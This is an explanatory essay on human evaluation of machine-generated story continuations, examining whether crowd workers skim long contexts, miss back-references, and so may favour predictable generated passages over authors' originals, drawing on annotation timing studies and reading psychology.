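# Whether crowd workers can judge long stories they do not read closely, and whether they prefer predictable continuations to the originals

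## How are story continuations judged, and what is the worry?

Automatic story generation is a branch of natural language processing in which a computer program writes fiction. In recent years the program has usually been a language model, a system that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Researchers test these programs mostly by asking people to judge the results. In a common test, they cut off a finished human-written story at some point, have one or more models continue it, and pay readers to say which version of the next passage is better. The part before the cut is the context. What the author wrote next is the original continuation (papers often call it "gold" or the "reference"), and what a model wrote is a generated continuation. The readers are mostly crowd workers, who earn a small fee per task on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific.

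This arrangement assumes that the worker knows the story well enough to tell which passage belongs in it. That assumption is safe when the context is a paragraph, but questionable when the context is several thousand words and the worker is paid less than a dollar.

### One test in detail

Wilmot and Keller (2021), in *A Temporal Variational Model for Story Generation*, ran a test of this kind with 50 stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of short fiction that Reddit users wrote from brief prompts. Five workers judged each story. Each worker saw the prompt, the first 20 sentences and five continuations: the original and four by systems built on GPT-2, a 2019 language model far weaker than current ones. The workers ranked the continuations from best to worst separately for overall impression, coherence (whether characters, places, actions and plot stay consistent) and fluency (how well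 written the passage is). They also had to summarise the story and explain their choice, which let the researchers throw out careless work.

The models continued a shared opening of 20 sentences because, when they wrote from the prompt alone, their stories diverged too much for workers to compare them reliably. The shared opening keeps the stories comparable, but it also gives workers more to read before they can judge them meaningfully.

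### Ratings and choices

Two simpler formats are more common than ranking five passages at once. In one, the worker rates a single text on a five-point scale (a Likert scale). In the other, pairwise choice, the worker picks the better of two texts. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that had used Mechanical Turk to evaluate stories, puns, metaphors and similar text. Of these, 24 used five-point scales and 23 used some form of ranking, including pairwise choice; a few used more than one format. Most of the scales had labels only at the ends, so each worker had to decide what a 3 meant. Most often, three workers judged each item.

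*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), a study of next-chapter writing, used pairwise choice, reasoning that people make relative judgments more reliably than absolute ones. It recruited its judges on Prolific from people employed in creative writing, which is not typical. Pairwise choice can take more work, however. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), a benchmark of 1,056 stories, used a five-point scale because ranking so many systems would have been tedious. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, had two freelance annotators score each piece separately against a rubric because comparing two long pieces side by side would have been more mentally demanding. Its main result was still a pairwise win rate, calculated afterwards from the separate scores, so a published win rate does not necessarily mean that anyone compared the two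 texts directly.

Crowd workers' ratings of a model's stories can depend on whether they also see human writing. Karpinska and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate how relevant GPT-2's stories were to their prompts. Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories gave them an average of 3.44 out of 5. Other workers, who also rated a human-written story for the same prompt on the same screen, gave GPT-2's stories 2.70. The researchers attribute the gap to calibration, arguing that workers become generous when they read one incoherent story after another.

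### What the judges are asked about

Fluency or grammar was the most frequent criterion in that survey (19 papers), followed by overall quality (12) and relevance to a prompt (10). Story papers often added coherence and likability. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), a survey of story evaluation, calls vague and inconsistent definitions of such criteria a long-standing problem. Two sets of definitions show why this matters. One comes from the experiments of Karpinska and colleagues, in which workers rated short story fragments. The other comes from *STORIUM* (Akoury, Wang and colleagues, 2020), in which players of an online storytelling game asked a model for the next entry in their own story, edited it, and rated it.

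| Criterion | Karpinska and colleagues: question to workers | Akoury and colleagues: definition for players |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency or grammar | How grammatically correct is the text? | Grammaticality |
| Coherence | How well do the sentences fit together? | Logical order of the sentences |
| Relevance | How relevant is the fragment to the prompt? | Fit with the current story |
| Likability | How enjoyable is the fragment? | Personal enjoyment |

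A worker can answer most of these questions without having read the context. Grammar and the order of sentences are visible in the passage itself, and enjoyment requires no particular knowledge. Relevance depends on text outside the passage, but in the left-hand column that text is only a prompt of a line or two. Judging fit with the current story requires knowing far more text, since a STORIUM story averages about 19,000 words and punctuation marks. Wilmot and Keller use "coherence" to mean consistency of characters and plot, which also depends on the context, but the other criterion called "coherence" does not. Two papers can therefore both report "coherence" when only one required its workers to know the story.

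### Why people and not a formula

Machine translation researchers have long scored output automatically by counting the short runs of words it shares with a human translation. BLEU is the best-known such score. This works tolerably for translation because two good translations of a sentence tend to resemble each other, but two good continuations of a story can be very different. If an author has a character burn a letter, a version in which she hides it under a floorboard may be just as good and share hardly a word with the original. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, concludes that comparison with a reference becomes less reliable the more open-ended the task. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) likewise notes that there is no single correct way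 to tell a story.

The Edinburgh experiment gives an idea of how bad the problem can be. Wilmot and Keller also scored their four systems against the originals using BLEU and a related metric, METEOR, on a larger set of 400 stories. Both versions of their new model scored higher than the two older systems on BLEU but lower on METEOR. The workers' rankings matched neither order. They favoured one version of the new model and one of the older systems over plain GPT-2, but saw no improvement in the other version.

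So researchers came to rely on human judgment, more because other methods had been ruled out than because anyone had shown it to be accurate. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) still calls it the gold standard, but notes that it is slow and mentally demanding, and that existing story benchmarks cover texts of only about 100 to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Agreement, reliability, validity

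A yardstick needs checking, and there are three different things to check.

Agreement is how much more often judges give the same ratings than they would by chance. Suppose two workers each choose between two continuations 100 times and pick the same one 70 times. If they had flipped coins, they would have matched about 50 times. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Perfect agreement gives 1 and coin-flipping gives 0. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can count a 1 against a 5 as worse than a 4 against a 5. Wilmot and Keller's workers reached an alpha of 0.35, which the researchers considered fairly low for a task they also called inherently subjective.

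A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Karpinska and colleagues ran the same task on three different days, using the same 200 human-written stories and new workers who met the same requirements. Average coherence was 4.11, 3.92 and 4.05. GPT-2's stories scored 3.82 in a separate run, so the human authors' lead ranged from 0.10 to 0.29 depending on the day.

A measurement is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture, and the workers' relevance scores did not mainly measure relevance. On the third of those days, workers gave the human-written stories 3.46 for relevance to their prompts, almost the same as the 3.44 that other workers gave GPT-2. Three English teachers rated the same stories on the same scale and gave the human authors 3.82 and GPT-2 2.54. They reported that relevance was the easiest thing to judge in the GPT-2 stories, because many of them strayed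 from the prompt almost immediately.

High agreement among workers does not guarantee that their judgments are valid. If three workers read only the last two sentences of the context and always chose the continuation that followed most smoothly from them, they would agree perfectly and make the same choices the next week, but none of them would have judged how the passage fits the story.

### The worry

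A real novel illustrates the same worry as the three imaginary workers. In Dickens's *Great Expectations*, the boy Pip steals food and a file for an escaped convict, Abel Magwitch, who then drops out of sight for most of the first forty chapters. When Magwitch returns as a weather-beaten stranger at the grown Pip's rooms in London, the scene and its mention of a file depend on the reader remembering Pip and Magwitch's early encounter on the marshes. The mention of the file is a back-reference, something in a continuation that a reader can understand or appreciate only by remembering an earlier part of the story. Wilmot and Keller (2021), in *Memory and Knowledge Augmented Language Models for Inferring Salience in Long-Form Stories*, use Magwitch to argue that in a long story the most relevant passages are often not the most recent ones.

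Suppose a worker has skimmed the context, reading it too fast or too partially to remember its details. The worker then compares the original scene with a generated version in which the visitor turns out to be a lawyer's clerk with news about Pip's allowance. In the original, the stranger who behaves like an old friend and the business with the file seem to come from nowhere, so the worker picks the generated version, where the clerk follows easily from the preceding pages.

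As a general argument this has four steps:

1. Crowd workers skim the context.
2. Skimming hides the back-references from them.
3. Without the back-references the original continuation looks odd, and a predictable one looks good.
4. Published rankings can therefore come out reversed, with the generated continuation above the original.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. Workers might skim and still catch the back-references that matter, because authors often remind their readers. They might miss them and still like the passage, because it reads well anyway. Or skimming might just make workers careless, which would add noise. Let close readers choose the original with probability p and skimmers with probability q, and let s be the share of judgments that come from skimmers. The original then wins a fraction (1 − s)p + sq of the comparisons. If skimmers only guess, q is one half,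 and an original that close readers prefer stays ahead as long as any close readers remain. Its lead shrinks, but collecting more judgments will make it detectable again. For the result to reverse, skimmers must prefer the other continuation. With invented figures of p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, the original falls behind once skimmers supply more than two thirds of the judgments, and collecting more judgments of the same kind then makes the wrong answer look more certain.

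Whether a ranking is "reversed" should be judged against the ranking that the same people would give after reading the context closely. Readers who prefer the generated continuation to the original have not necessarily made a mistake, because the author's version is only one of many good continuations, which was also the argument against BLEU. By this standard, the worry also applies to tests that don't include the original, since a generator that continues earlier plot threads could lose to one that ignores them.

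Several papers from 2019 on make parts of this argument, but none of them reaches its conclusion. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Story Infilling* (Ippolito, Grangier and colleagues, 2019) asked Mechanical Turk workers to choose between two fillings for a gap in a paragraph from a children's book. In the check questions, where one filling was the original text, the workers did little better than guess. The researchers blamed the difficulty of the task and hired two experts instead. The paragraphs were at most 130 word pieces long, so forgotten context can hardly have been the cause. Akoury and colleagues wrote a year later that their stories were far too long for crowd workers to evaluate reliably, which leaves open whether the errors lean in a particular direction. Wilmot and Keller's salience paper comes closest. It rules out low-cost crowd workers for marking the important events in a novel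 because reading a local passage is not enough, but it is about labelling events, not choosing between continuations. *Re3* (2022), which describes a system for longer stories, told its evaluators to "quickly read or skim" and conceded that they might miss many details. The researchers expected this to produce noisy labels and poor agreement. *SWAG* (2024) gave a similar instruction for pairs of stories of up to 5,000 words each, and still asked which of the two had the more coherent and consistent plot.

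In the Edinburgh ranking test, Wilmot and Keller's workers ranked the original above all four generated continuations on every question. But the context was only 20 sentences long, and the generated text came from GPT-2, whose mistakes a reader can often spot without remembering the earlier sentences.

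## Do crowd workers read the texts they judge?

An early study used STORIUM, an online storytelling game in which one player narrates and the others each write for a character. The average story has 19,278 tokens across about 78 entries. Akoury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the next entry and wanted to know whether Mechanical Turk workers would rate the results the same way the players did.

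### Workers and a very long story

The researchers could not show workers a whole story, so they showed them the text the model received. This text was at most 1,024 word pieces (roughly 750 words) and consisted of the introduction to the scene, the challenge facing the characters, one character's biography, the game cards in play and the previous entry. The workers then rated a generated entry of up to four sentences. Three workers judged each entry, with 100 entries from each of two versions of the model. One version drew each next word from the 40 most probable words (top-k sampling), and the other from the smallest set of words with a combined probability of 90% (nucleus sampling). The researchers paid $0.50 per entry, or $15 an hour assuming each entry took two minutes. Workers had to be in the US or the UK and have completed over 1,000 tasks with a 99% approval rate.

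The crowd workers barely agreed with one another, with Fleiss' kappa between 0.07 and 0.20 on every question. The researchers then repeated the task with no context, so they dropped the question about relevance. The table lists the results for top-k sampling first and nucleus sampling second, with the players' own ratings for comparison.

| Criterion | Kappa, with context | Kappa, without context | Workers' average, with context | Players' average |
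|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 3.59 / 3.47 | 3.96 / 3.76 |
| Coherence | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 3.50 / 3.44 | 3.41 / 2.96 |
| Likability | 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 3.27 / 3.22 | 3.32 / 3.21 |
| Relevance | 0.09 / 0.13 | not asked | 3.32 / 3.27 | 2.55 / 2.47 |

The fluency row is unexpected because workers can judge grammar without any context, yet they agreed on it far less when the context was on the screen. The most likely explanation is that people hurry through both the context and the entry when they see a long block of text. This is consistent with the median time between submissions, from which Akoury and colleagues concluded that most workers had not read the context.

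The second run dropped a question as well as the context, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing the context alone, and most of it was in fluency. For the nucleus version, agreement on coherence rose only from 0.20 to 0.23.

The average ratings support the same conclusion as the kappas. Players, who knew the story, rated relevance far lower than the other three criteria, while workers rated all four about the same. For the top-k version, the workers' four averages are within a third of a point of each other, while the players' span 1.4 points. The workers' ratings are roughly what one would expect if they formed a single impression of a passage and used it for all four criteria.

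However, closer reading might not have closed the gap, because the workers saw perhaps a twentieth of the story. Even a careful worker could not have noticed if the generated entry contradicted something from ten scenes earlier. The high relevance scores could therefore be due to workers not reading the text they were given or to that text leaving out context they needed, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

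### Asking the people who wrote the story

Akoury and colleagues had the players rate each generated entry when they published their edited version of it. Because the players had helped write the context, no one had to be paid to read it.

The researchers used the edits as a second measure. They counted how much of the generated text remained in the published entry, ignoring matches made up only of words like "the" and "of", and divided by the length of the generated text. If a player kept 12 words out of 80, the score would be 15%. The averages were 15.6% for top-k and 9.9% for nucleus sampling.

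Whether players kept generated text depended mainly on whether it fitted the story. For the top-k version, the share of text a player kept had a correlation of 0.51 with their relevance rating and only 0.13 with their fluency rating, which was not distinguishable from zero. In interviews, nine of ten players said relevance most needed improvement. One weakness of the measure is that a model can score higher just by repeating characters' names. Players kept 29.5% of the generated proper nouns but only 13.5% of other words, and many of those nouns named characters already in the story.

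Collecting about 200 ratings and 175 edits for each version from informed judges took three months, and the platform only suits models that write in STORIUM's format. It also can't be used to test whether readers prefer generated continuations to originals. The player has not written the next entry yet, so there is no original to compare, and players who have just requested machine help know where the text came from.

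### What the platform's clock recorded

Mechanical Turk reported the work time for each task in seconds. In the STORIUM experiment, the average was ten minutes, more than enough time to read 750 words and rate four sentences. A researcher who checked only that figure would have concluded that the workers were careful.

Recorded work times could overstate how long workers spent on each task, because workers often accepted several tasks at once and the time counted toward all of them. If a worker accepts ten tasks together, waits five minutes and then submits one every 15 seconds, the first has a recorded time of five and a quarter minutes and the last seven and a half, although none took more than 15 seconds of attention. Measuring the time between a worker's consecutive submissions avoids this problem. Karpinska and colleagues did this for stories of at most 150 words. One worker's recorded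 average was 360 seconds, but the real average was 22 seconds and the median was 13.

Even corrected averages can be misleading, because they still include the waiting time as one long gap before each burst of submissions. For example, nine gaps of 13 seconds and one of 20 minutes have a mean of 132 seconds but a median of 13.

This explains why workers in the same study had longer average times than three English teachers who did the same task. Workers averaged 135.3 seconds on each human-written story on the first day, and the teachers averaged 69.8. On GPT-2's stories, workers averaged 91.5 seconds and teachers 87.3. It is much more likely that a few long pauses raised the workers' averages than that they read more carefully than the teachers. The teachers slowed down on GPT-2's stories, trying to work out what the author could have meant. The workers apparently sped up, but their averages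 are not a reliable measure of reading time.

### Even a paragraph is too long for some

Workers in these experiments read only a prompt and a paragraph, so they had no long context to skip. Karpinska and colleagues took 200 prompts from WritingPrompts, each with a human-written story and a GPT-2 story, and cut each story at the end of a sentence to keep it within the 150-word limit. Three workers rated each story on the four criteria. They earned $0.20 for rating one story, or $0.35 for rating two on one screen.

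Many workers still rushed. The researchers removed every rating by workers whose median time per story was under 40 seconds, a threshold they called a low bar. This excluded about 42% of the ratings on average, ranging from 20% to 72% across experiments.

On the second of the three days the researchers ran the same task, excluding the fast workers raised the average coherence score for human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. Grammar rose from 3.86 to 4.04, while relevance and likability hardly changed. The fast workers had evidently been giving good paragraphs low scores for coherence, which is hard to explain if they had read them.

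With the invented figures in the first section, the original fell behind only when skimmers supplied more than two thirds of the judgments. It would stay ahead if they supplied an average of 42%, but not if they supplied 72%. These shares come from ratings of single paragraphs, however, and may leave out slow workers who also skimmed. The share may be higher when the context is several thousand words long.

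Researchers usually guard against careless ratings by admitting only workers with a good record. Karpinska and colleagues tested this by adding one requirement at a time: an approval rate above 90%, then at least 1,000 approved tasks, then residence in an English-speaking country. Workers who met all three agreed with each other most, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27 on relevance and 0.14 on coherence. But the next batch of workers, who met the same requirements on another day, had alphas of 0.02 and −0.03, no better than chance. Even with a stricter filter, a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks, 35% of the ratings were still below the 40-second threshold.

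Approval rates do little to distinguish careful workers from careless ones because researchers seldom reject anyone's work. By one estimate that the paper cites, 95% of workers had a rate of 98% or higher. Country mattered more. Workers from countries where English is not the main language rated the coherence of the human-written stories at 3.45, well below the other groups' ratings, but this may reflect their command of English more than a lack of effort.

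The researchers also had workers rate the human-written and GPT-2 stories side by side instead of separately, and had teachers rate them. Each cell in the table gives the average for human-written stories, then the average for GPT-2's. The ranges in the top row cover the three days.

| Judges and format | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind of story only | 3.86–4.00 / 3.94 | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 | 3.37–3.73 / 3.42 |
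| Workers, both on one screen | 3.83 / 3.82 | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.48 / 2.99 |
| Teachers, human-written stories first | 4.50 / 4.56 | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

(The paper's running text sets the teachers' scores for GPT-2 against worker averages of 4.11, 3.71 and 3.37. In its results table those are the workers' first-day scores for human-written stories.)

The near-tie in the top row is at least partly a matter of calibration, not proof that workers do not read. The workers in the middle row met the same requirements, and when they saw both stories on the screen, they rated the human one higher by 0.79 points for relevance and 0.44 for coherence. Enough of them must have read enough to notice that GPT-2's story had drifted off topic.

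The teachers managed without seeing the stories side by side or knowing that a machine had written the second batch. But besides their training, they had more practice than most of the crowd workers. All three rated the 200 human-written stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later, so they already had a clear idea of what deserved a 4 when they began the second batch. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle their scale. Most workers rated one or two stories and left, though a very few rated more than half of the set. Practice therefore explains some of the difference between the teachers' ratings and the crowd's, but the experiment does not show how much.

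The workers' low agreement with one another also hints that they did not read closely. On the relevance of GPT-2's stories, where the faults were plainest, the teachers' alpha was 0.54. The workers' alpha was 0.10 when they saw only those stories and 0.06 when they saw both kinds. Uniform generosity would not explain this, because equally generous workers would still have agreed on which stories strayed furthest. Low agreement does not prove carelessness, since workers who were each generous in their own way would also have disagreed, but carelessness is the more natural explanation given the timing data.

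Careful readers are sometimes inconsistent too. Two of the teachers met to discuss 60 stories on which they had disagreed most. In about 20% of cases, one of them contradicted their own earlier rating. After talking, they reached a consensus on 80% of the stories. Three other certified teachers, hired through the freelance site Upwork, gave comparable ratings and agreed with each other more.

### How long does reading take?

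A task's pay rate implies a reading speed, which can be compared with normal speeds to check whether workers have time to read the text. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies of reading rate and found that adults silently read English fiction at an average of 260 words a minute. Most adults read between 200 and 320. The table shows how long three lengths of text take to read at those speeds, and what the reading time alone costs at $15 an hour.

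| Text | Time at 260 words a minute | Range (320 to 200 words a minute) | Cost of reading at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 35 seconds | 28 to 45 seconds | $0.14 |
| 1,000 words | 3 min 51 s | 3 min 8 s to 5 min | $0.96 |
| A whole STORIUM story (19,278 tokens) | 74 minutes | 60 to 96 minutes | $18.54 |

The last row slightly overstates the reading time because some tokens are punctuation. If one token in eight is punctuation, an average reader needs about 65 minutes.

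The 40-second threshold is reasonable for a 150-word story. It leaves an average reader five seconds for the prompt and all four ratings, so anyone who finishes sooner, apart from the occasional very fast reader, cannot have read and thought about the story. The worker with a median of 13 seconds would have had to read at more than 600 words a minute, even if the ratings took no time. Brysbaert's review reports that the reading researcher Carver put skimming for ideas at 450 words a minute and scanning for a particular word at 650.

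STORIUM's workers could have been shown up to 750 words of context, which would take about three minutes to read. The researchers based the fee on two minutes for reading and rating together. A worker who kept to that time could have read at most 520 words, so when the context was near its full length, the fee did not cover reading all of it.

The experiment called for 600 judgments and cost $300 in fees. If workers had read the full story before each judgment, at the same hourly rate, the fees would have been about $11,000. An entry halfway through the story requires only half the reading, but even $5,500 is a lot for comparing two settings of one model. This expense probably explains why the instructions for *Re3* told evaluators to skim.

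A fixed fee also rewards workers who do not read. At $0.20 a story, someone who took as long as the teachers did on the human-written stories would have earned about $10 an hour, below the researchers' target of $14. Someone who took 13 seconds would have earned $55. Raising the fee in proportion to length pays careful readers fairly, but it makes skipping even more lucrative, so it does not ensure that workers read unless someone checks. If a task with 1,000 words of context paid $0.96, a worker who finished it in 40 seconds would make $86 an hour.

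Qualified readers are also affordable for stories of this length. Karpinska and colleagues put the cost of rating 200 stories at $144 with Mechanical Turk workers, $187.50 with teachers they knew, and $262.50 with teachers from Upwork.

Few researchers checked whether workers read the texts. Of the 45 papers in Karpinska and colleagues' survey, only the STORIUM paper reported how long workers actually spent on the task. Practices do not seem to have improved much since. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of how researchers use human judges for long generated texts, found that 6% of papers filtered their data with attention checks or similar steps, and that 22% described any procedure to ensure the quality of the judgments.

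### Newer timings

Most of the timing evidence comes from short texts. The newer studies do not make up for the shortage of such evidence on long texts, but they do show how attentive workers behave.

Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, had 64 fluent English speakers judge feedback that language models had written on very short stories, many of them five sentences long. The median time per example was 82.3 seconds. Five such sentences take about 20 seconds to read, so most of the time went on writing a comment on the story, reading the feedback and answering several questions. Even with stories this short, the researchers needed a good deal of supervision to be confident that people had read them. They had annotators write their comment first to make them read carefully, trained them, gave them a qualifying quiz and checked each person's median time after every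 batch. They still threw out about 360 of some 5,760 responses and had other annotators redo them.

People doing the same annotation task spend very different amounts of time on it. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared pairs of 450-word stories. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, while an average reader would need about 208 seconds just to read both stories.

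The time someone spends on a task can show that they did not read everything, but not what they skipped. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) gives a rough record of this by tracking which words annotators moved the mouse over while they chose between two chatbot answers. They seldom skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more towards the end. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. The researchers conclude that annotators often decide before they finish reading, and suspect that people recognise the worse answer early and then stop reading it.

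These annotators judged chatbot answers rather than stories, but they covered slightly more of the prompt than of either answer, which is mildly reassuring for story evaluation. However, the prompt in such a task is usually a short question, and the answers make no sense without it. A story's context is many times longer than the passages that follow it, and those passages often make tolerable sense without it. Annotators who read a chat prompt may therefore not read a story's context as closely. The incentives and the STORIUM experiment both suggest that workers skip more as the context grows, but none of these studies timed crowd workers on a context of several thousand words.

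### Workers who let a chatbot answer

Since late 2022, workers have also been able to avoid reading by pasting the task into a chatbot and submitting its answer. The rate researchers find depends heavily on where they look.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people on each. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted something for every open-ended question, or who admitted to using a model. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests some of them were working together or were the same person.

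The survey included a multiple-choice question to test whether participants had understood a paragraph. Three commercial chatbots all answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the flagged participants did, compared with 90.9% of the rest. Xu and Malkin suspect that the flagged participants used a model for the questions that required writing and clicked through the others without paying attention. If so, a story evaluation that asks for a rating and a sentence of explanation could receive a thoughtful explanation written by a model and a meaningless rating from the worker. Wilmot and Keller used workers' written reasons to weed out careless judges in 2021, but such reasons are now a much less reliable check.

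Filtering by time does not catch these workers either. Speed reveals people who click without reading, but it is a poor guide to people who copy text back and forth between two windows. Flagged participants took a median of 607 seconds, against 372 for the others, though with so few people the difference could be chance. Many researchers expect the opposite. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by a model, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign of it.

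Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Its weaknesses still matter for reading the papers that relied on it, but new studies have to recruit elsewhere, and the results on Prolific are much better. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched them against 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with 1.00% of the submissions, and the rate did not rise over that period. The true rate of AI use could be higher, because the histories leave out other chatbots, which most of these workers also used, or lower, because weekly ChatGPT users may be more tempted than the average worker.

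That low rate makes it unlikely that chatbots are secretly doing most of the judging on Prolific, but they could still distort a particular study of long stories, for three reasons. First, workers did use ChatGPT for closed questions, which Prolific's own detector does not screen. About half of the assisted submissions included a choice, a rating or an exact answer. Second, assistance was more common in submissions that took longer and paid more, as reading a long story would. Xu and Malkin saw no such increase when they doubled their survey to ten minutes, but they compared just 50 people with 50. Third, workers risked little by using ChatGPT, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 on which they had made a decision after expressly forbidding AI.

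A few workers also accounted for most of the assistance. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of it, and without them the rate falls from 1.00% to 0.40%. A few such workers hardly affect a large survey in which each person answers once, but story evaluations often rely on a small number of judges who each rate many items. In Karpinska and colleagues' experiments, very few workers supplied more than half of the ratings, and any one of them could have moved the average if they had stopped reading.

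## What do hurried readers miss, and what do they judge by?

Many workers read too fast, but they may still make some connections to earlier text without effort. If this is true of back-references, hurried workers will catch most of them. Psychologists have studied such connections for over thirty years, mostly by timing people as they read very short stories.

### How a reader connects distant sentences

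In one of these stories, Mary is a strict vegetarian. A few sentences later, after the story has moved on to other things, she orders a cheeseburger and fries. The order fits the sentences around it, a property psychologists call local coherence. Readers will find it odd only if they recall that Mary is a vegetarian, and by then that fact has dropped out of working memory, the handful of things a person can keep in mind at once.

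Theorists agree that readers fit each new sentence to whatever is in working memory. O'Brien and Myers point out that theorists disagree about how much readers also draw on text from much earlier when the nearby text already makes sense.

McKoon and Ratcliff (1992) proposed the minimalist hypothesis, that readers automatically make only those inferences that rest on easily available information or that they need to connect neighbouring sentences. Any further inference takes a purpose and some effort. According to Tapiero, a minimalist would still expect readers to link distant parts of a text when they are using a special strategy, when the task encourages it, or when a break in local coherence makes them look further back for an explanation.

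A break of that kind could help the original continuation. When Magwitch turns up at Pip's rooms, his behaviour is puzzling enough to make a reader wonder who he is. The reader may then remember the convict, but only if they have read the opening chapters.

According to the rival, memory-based accounts, readers need no such prompt. Each word automatically reactivates whatever in memory shares features with it, however far back the reader met that information. Through this process, called resonance, "cheeseburger" can bring back Mary's vegetarianism.

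In 1993, Albrecht and O'Brien tested whether readers make such links. Stewart, Kidd and Haigh describe the design in *Early Sensitivity to Discourse-Level Anomalies* (2009). Some participants read that Mary was a vegetarian and others that she loved junk food, and then all of them read the same sentence about the cheeseburger. Those who had read that she was a vegetarian took longer to read it. Since the sentence was identical and fitted its neighbours, the delay must have come from the earlier description. Readers had recalled a distant fact that they did not need for local coherence, which is hard to reconcile with strict minimalism.

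Singer, Graesser and Trabasso (1994), in *Minimal or Global Inference during Reading*, likewise argued that the evidence on distant links contradicted the minimalist hypothesis. Another reply, *Minimalism versus constructionism*, called the contrast a false dichotomy because readers often have to picture the whole situation even to connect two adjacent sentences.

Recordings of brain activity support this. In experiments by Van Berkum and colleagues that Stewart and colleagues review, people read a passage implying that Jane's brother had been quick, then read that Jane told him he was exceptionally slow. The word "slow" produced a brain response that typically follows words that fit badly. When the researchers left out the earlier passage, the effect disappeared. A worker who skips the context, like the participants who weren't shown that passage, has no reason to find the sentence odd.

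It is less clear how quickly readers make the link. Guzman and Klin (2000), in *Maintaining global coherence in reading*, concluded that readers reactivate the earlier information automatically but connect it with what they are reading only at the end of a sentence or when given extra time. But when Stewart and colleagues had 30 people read stories one word at a time, people slowed down at the contradictory words themselves. In one of these stories, a singer already standing at the centre of the stage moves to the centre of the stage. If Guzman and Klin are right, a reader in a hurry could recall the relevant fact and still move on before connecting it.

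All of these experiments used texts of about a paragraph, and participants could not skip ahead. The results show what can happen when someone has read the earlier passage, which is the best case for a worker judging a story.

### Slowing down without noticing

Readers can slow down at a contradiction without realizing that anything is wrong. Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023), in *Text validation*, first confirmed that people slowed down at contradictions. They then asked people to judge whether such sentences were consistent with what came before, and these readers missed almost half of the contradictions. In a third experiment, they turned the same sentences into direct questions, and people did about as well on the contradictory items as on the consistent ones. People evidently remembered the information and could use it when asked, but many did not notice that a sentence conflicted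 with it.

In *Validation of illustrated texts*, Frick and Schüler (2026) repeated the judgment task with readers from Prolific. In one of their 20 stories, two elderly men walk through a park and see people playing either chess or a card game. After about 70 words on other matters, one of the men wants to go back to the chess game. The readers saw a worked example of a contradiction and then judged every sentence. The researchers excluded anyone who failed too many attention checks, which left 180 people.

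Those readers caught 57% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged about 4% of the matching sentences, in stories that were each under 200 words long. In a memory test at the end, readers who had seen the card-game version without pictures still picked the card game 66% of the time, somewhat more often than they had caught the contradiction (56%). Forgetting may explain some of the misses, but Singer and colleagues' third experiment suggests that it is not the main cause.

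Adding a few more judges per item would not help much if the researchers take a majority vote. If three workers each catch 57% of contradictions independently, a majority catches about 60% (0.57³ + 3 × 0.57² × 0.43). At least one of the three catches the contradiction in 92% of cases, so a majority vote discards most of what the extra workers add.

Story evaluators usually have a harder task than these readers, because their contexts are longer and nobody asks them to check each sentence. But a story can contain much more glaring contradictions than a card game turning into chess, such as a dead character walking into the room, which judges would probably penalize more.

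Contradictions also differ from back-references. Psychologists study contradictions because they can time readers' reactions to them, but a reader who enjoys an echo of chapter one may not slow down at all. If generated text contains more contradictions and the original more back-references, missing either one favours the generated continuation, because workers don't mark it down for its contradictions or credit the original for its back-references. Missing a back-reference, unlike missing a contradiction, can also make good writing look like a mistake.

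### Some references are easier to follow than others

How an author refers to something earlier also affects whether readers make the connection. *Reading* (McKoon, 1991), a report for a US Air Force research office, describes experiments with three-sentence texts about two characters, such as Mary and John. A later sentence referred to one of them only as "she" or "he". The words appeared at 250 milliseconds each, or 240 words a minute, close to normal reading speed. The researchers then showed a name and measured how quickly readers recognised it from the text. Readers who had worked out that "she" was Mary should have recognised "Mary" faster than "John".

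McKoon concludes that at that speed readers had not settled who the pronoun meant, although Mary was the only woman in the text. Readers identified the right person only when the text was slower, they had a reason to do so, and the researchers made the task easier.

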